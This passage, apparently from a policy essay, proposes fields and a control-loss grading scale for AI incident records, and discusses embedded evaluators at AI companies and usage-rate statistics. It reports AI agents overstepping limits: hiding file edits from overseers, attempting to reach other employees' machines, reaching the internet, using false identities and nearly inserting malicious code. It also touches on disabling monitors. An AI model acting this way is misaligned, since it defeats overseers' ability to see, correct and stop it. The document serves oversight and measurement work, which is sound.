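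The access field should separate what a system could do from what it was allowed to do. Stix and colleagues call the first "affordances", the resources and opportunities available to the system, and the second "permissions". OpenAI reports that its models reached the public internet in two sets of tests run by outside organizations. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, whereas the testing company Irregular had intended its tests to be isolated. The models had the same affordance in both cases but permission in only one. Reviewers should also record any access the agent gained for itself, because finding an open connection shows less ability to defeat controls than breaking through a closed one.

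Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If each event has its own entry and events with the same cause share a reference number, analysts can count them either way. Gomez and colleagues sort shared causes into technical, capability and contextual, with a different time window for each. For example, two companies' agents might exploit the same software flaw (technical), or two unrelated models might both learn to imitate a user's approval (capability).

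### An illustrative control scale

The fields hold the evidence, and a grade makes it easier to compare events. The grade in this scale depends on what happened to people's control, not on what might have followed:

| Grade | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kept | Could the overseers observe, correct and stop the system throughout, by the means they were relying on? |
| 1 | Weakened | Did one means of oversight fail while another, which people were using, did the same job? |
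| 2 | Lost, then easily restored | Did the overseers lose the ability to observe, correct or stop the system, then restore it with routine steps of their own? |
| 3 | Lost, then restored at high cost | Did they need outside help, or have to shut down or rebuild something that people depended on? |
| 4 | Not restored | Have attempts to restore control failed, or would success cost more than people can accept? |

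Reviewers assign the highest grade whose test is met. If they lack the evidence to decide, they enter "undetermined", following the UK Airprox Board's category for near collisions with too little information. They assign a separate grade for each group of overseers, so an agent that ignores a customer but still obeys its developer could get a 2 for the customer and a 0 for the developer.

The hidden edits at Anthropic and the attempted connections at OpenAI did no reported damage, so MIT's scale would probably give both a 1. The control side separates them:

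| Field | Hidden edits at Anthropic | Attempted connections at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Means of oversight | The developer's file permissions and change history | The developer's limits on access to employees' machines |
| Outcome | Effective | Attempted, for other employees' machines |
| What ended the event | A planned safeguard if a routine check found the edits, otherwise chance | Probably a planned safeguard |
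| Safeguards left | Probably the transcript of the model's actions | The access restrictions |
| Knowing conduct | High confidence, from the model's actions and internal activity | Low confidence |
| Setting | Internal testing, not elicited | Internal use |
| Control grade | 1 or 2 | 0 |

The grade for the hidden edits depends on whether a monitor or reviewer was checking transcripts at the time. If so, Anthropic had a second way to see the edits, and the grade is 1. If staff relied on the change history alone, they could not see what the model had done until they found out some other way, and the grade is 2. Anthropic could determine the grade from its own records without estimating the chance of a disaster.

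The OpenAI event matters even with a control grade of 0, because the model did something it had no good reason to do. The record should count the attempt. If such attempts became ten times as common and all of them failed, the control grades would stay at 0, but the outcome field would show the increase.

The higher grades can also apply to incidents that cause no damage. The hypothetical payroll agent would get a 3 because staff could remove its access only by stopping everyone's pay. The intrusion at Hugging Face would also get a 3 because an outside company had to cut the agents off.

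The false identities in the UK AI Security Institute's test show a limit of the scale. The control grade would be 0 or 1, because the Institute's staff could stop the runs and reported no attempt to deceive them. Yet the agent came close to getting malicious code into a public project. To judge how dangerous an agent is, people also need the fields, the harm grade and a separate judgement about near misses.

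### Objections to grading control

Reviewers will disagree about control grades, as they did about damage in the MIT pilot. They can use logs to establish when a monitor stopped, but they may still disagree about what counts as "routine steps" or "high cost". Since Sidhu and colleagues accept that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, a database could publish two reviewers' grades whenever they differ. It should also report agreement for each field, so that readers can see whether the problem is the whole scale or one badly worded question.

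Tracking a trend depends more on reviewers being consistent over time than on their being right. Reviewers who always grade slightly too high will still capture the trend, but reviewers who become stricter each year will distort it. A database could check for this by having reviewers regrade 50 old incidents every year without seeing the earlier grades. If the average moved from 1.2 to 1.6, the reviewers' standards had changed.

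A second objection is that intent is rarely knowable. Gomez and colleagues exclude it for that reason and because officials don't need it to decide whether countries should coordinate. The World Health Organization's reporting rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. The same reasoning supports leaving intent out of the control grade, and none of the five tests measures it.

Evidence of knowing conduct is still useful later, when a developer wants to predict whether the behaviour will recur. The field covers something narrower than intent, namely whether the system had information about a limit and then acted to get around it or hide the breach. Reviewers can leave the field empty at first and add to it in follow-up reports. They should never require this evidence before admitting an event, because that would exclude the cases that are hardest to prove.

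More reports could make the serious ones easier to miss. Sidhu and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which staff who get too many alerts stop examining them carefully. They recommend merging duplicates and ranking alerts, provided that the rules can't hide serious categories or new kinds of anomaly. The control grade would help with the ranking. Suppose a developer records 1,000 events in a quarter, of which 950 are graded 0, 40 are graded 1 and ten are graded higher. The developer could send a regulator individual reports on those ten and a table of totals for the rest. A serious event could be graded 0 by mistake, so someone outside the team that graded the events should read a random sample of the 950.

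Developers' incentive to look less hard for interference is a more serious difficulty. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers hold almost all the early evidence of most kinds of AI incident and have the least institutional reason to report it. Grading control could make this worse, because a developer that installs a better monitor will find more interference and appear to have less control over its models than a competitor that doesn't look.

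Publishing the quality of the search alongside the results would reduce the penalty for searching thoroughly. A developer could report what share of its agents' work it monitors and how many planted examples its monitors catch. A regulator should worry more about a company that reports no incidents but monitors 5% of its agents' work than about one that reports two hundred and monitors 95%. But a company could choose planted examples that are easy to catch, so someone independent would have to choose them.

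Grades may also alarm the public. A newspaper could report a "grade 2 loss of control" when an agent had hidden a trivial change from one team for an afternoon. Stix and colleagues worry that such false alarms would make people dismiss the real danger. Publishing the harm grade next to the control grade would help, although some journalists will still quote only the higher number. Reserving "loss of control" for grade 4 and perhaps the worst cases in grade 3 would also help.

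Keeping low-graded incidents secret would do more harm than publishing them, because people would have to judge AI agents by screenshots and the occasional large scandal. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) argued that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems do. METR, which Painter heads, already publishes graded incidents that caused no damage.

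### Who could fill in the fields

Database editors who work from news reports can usually record the harm, the setting and the parties involved. They seldom know which safeguards remained or how long people lacked control. Users know whether they could stop their own agent, but they can't see the developer's monitors. The developer can fill in nearly every field, though it has the conflict of interest just described.

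Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company, could supply some of what is missing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such a team ongoing, employee-like access and listed incident reporting among its tasks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says these evaluators can report incidents, but notes that no standards exist for what information they should have or how they should report their findings. An agreed set of incident fields could become part of such a standard.

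External evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. The hidden edits are a small example, because they involved a version of the model earlier than Anthropic's final one.

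OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. The terms of three arrangements from late 2026 differ in ways that affect which fields the assessors could fill in:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
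| Access | "Employee-like" | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed rules | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations and many past transcripts |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

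METR's access looks best suited to recording time, cost and remaining safeguards, because assessors can ask staff questions and use internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the team's size and the company's power over redactions, while Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company can't block METR's conclusions.

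Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces the pilot that is closest in subject. The pilot's team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms, including during internal use, and whether people could detect the relevant reasoning. These questions correspond closely to the fields for the means of oversight, the outcome and knowing conduct.

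Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which would leave a serious gap in an incident record. If an unreleased OpenAI model hid its edits as the early Mythos Preview did, Transluce might be able to tell only a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

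Redactions could remove much of the evidence even where assessors can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping competitors, a natural concern in a study of how quickly its research is advancing. Incident fields should be easier to publish. An entry such as "Monitor inactive for 40 minutes, one tested safeguard left" would reveal little about how to train a model, although a description of how the agent disabled the monitor might help an attacker.

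These terms are still better than what came before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review, although it made no redactions. An assessor who sees only a company's own report can check its reasoning but can't discover an incident that the company left out.

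Critics doubt that the new arrangements go far enough. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do it voluntarily.

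Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises a more basic objection, that METR has too few staff, close social ties to the industry, and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. These weaknesses matter most when an assessor has to judge whether a company is acting responsibly. They matter less for factual questions, such as whether a log was incomplete on a certain date, because a second team can check the answer. But friendly assessors could still overlook cases that might embarrass the company, so the second team should choose some cases itself.

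Assessors also need a method suited to rare events. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' safety claims. Suppose a developer claims that its agents almost never hide their actions, and an assessor reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions without finding a case. The assessor can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But if the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size has only a 3% chance of containing a case. To find such rare events, assessors would have to run their own monitors over all the logs, which requires much broader access than reading a selection of transcripts.

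### Figures that need a count of total use

Even a complete list of incidents can't show how often AI systems interfere with oversight unless someone also counts how much people use them. The following figures are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions | 1 million | 5 million |
| Recorded attempts at interference | 200 | 600 |
| Effective attempts | 20 | 90 |
| Attempts per million sessions | 200 | 120 |
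| Effective attempts per million sessions | 20 | 18 |
| Share of attempts that were effective | 10% | 15% |

Recorded attempts tripled between the two years, but agents made fewer of them per session. Safeguards also stopped a smaller share of the attempts, a setback that neither the count nor the rate per session would reveal. The share of attempts that succeeded is probably higher than recorded in both years, because a blocked attempt usually leaves a log entry, while successful concealment may leave none.

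The count of use has to cover the same sessions as the count of incidents. Suppose the developer monitored every session in the first year but only two million of the five million in the second. The second year's 600 attempts then come from two million sessions, so the rate is 300 per million instead of 120, which is a rise of 50% from the first year rather than a fall of 40%.

The unit used to report rates also matters. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives one rate per interaction, another per response and another per training episode, so readers can't compare them directly. Sessions are a poor unit if agents' tasks are getting longer, because an agent that works all day has more opportunities to break a rule than one that works for a minute. Rates per hour of agent work or per action would be better, and attempts per opportunity would be best where a developer can identify the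 opportunities, such as each time an agent meets a restriction.

Analysts can calculate the typical time to restore control, or the share of events that ended by chance, from the incident records alone, without a count of total use. If the share ending by chance rose from 5% to 20%, planned safeguards would appear to be stopping a smaller share of events. These figures can still mislead if the cases developers report are unrepresentative.

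Gomez and colleagues point out that public records contain too few AI incidents to establish a reliable baseline, and that private developers hold most of the data on everyday use. They expect that establishing one will require collecting data over a sustained period and probably pooling it across several developers. Without agreed categories, each developer in effect sets its own baseline.

Developers may consider their usage totals commercially sensitive. An embedded assessor could check a company's total and let the company publish only the rate. Anyone combining rates from several companies would still need confidential access to the totals, because a simple average would give a company with 10,000 sessions the same weight as one with 10 million.
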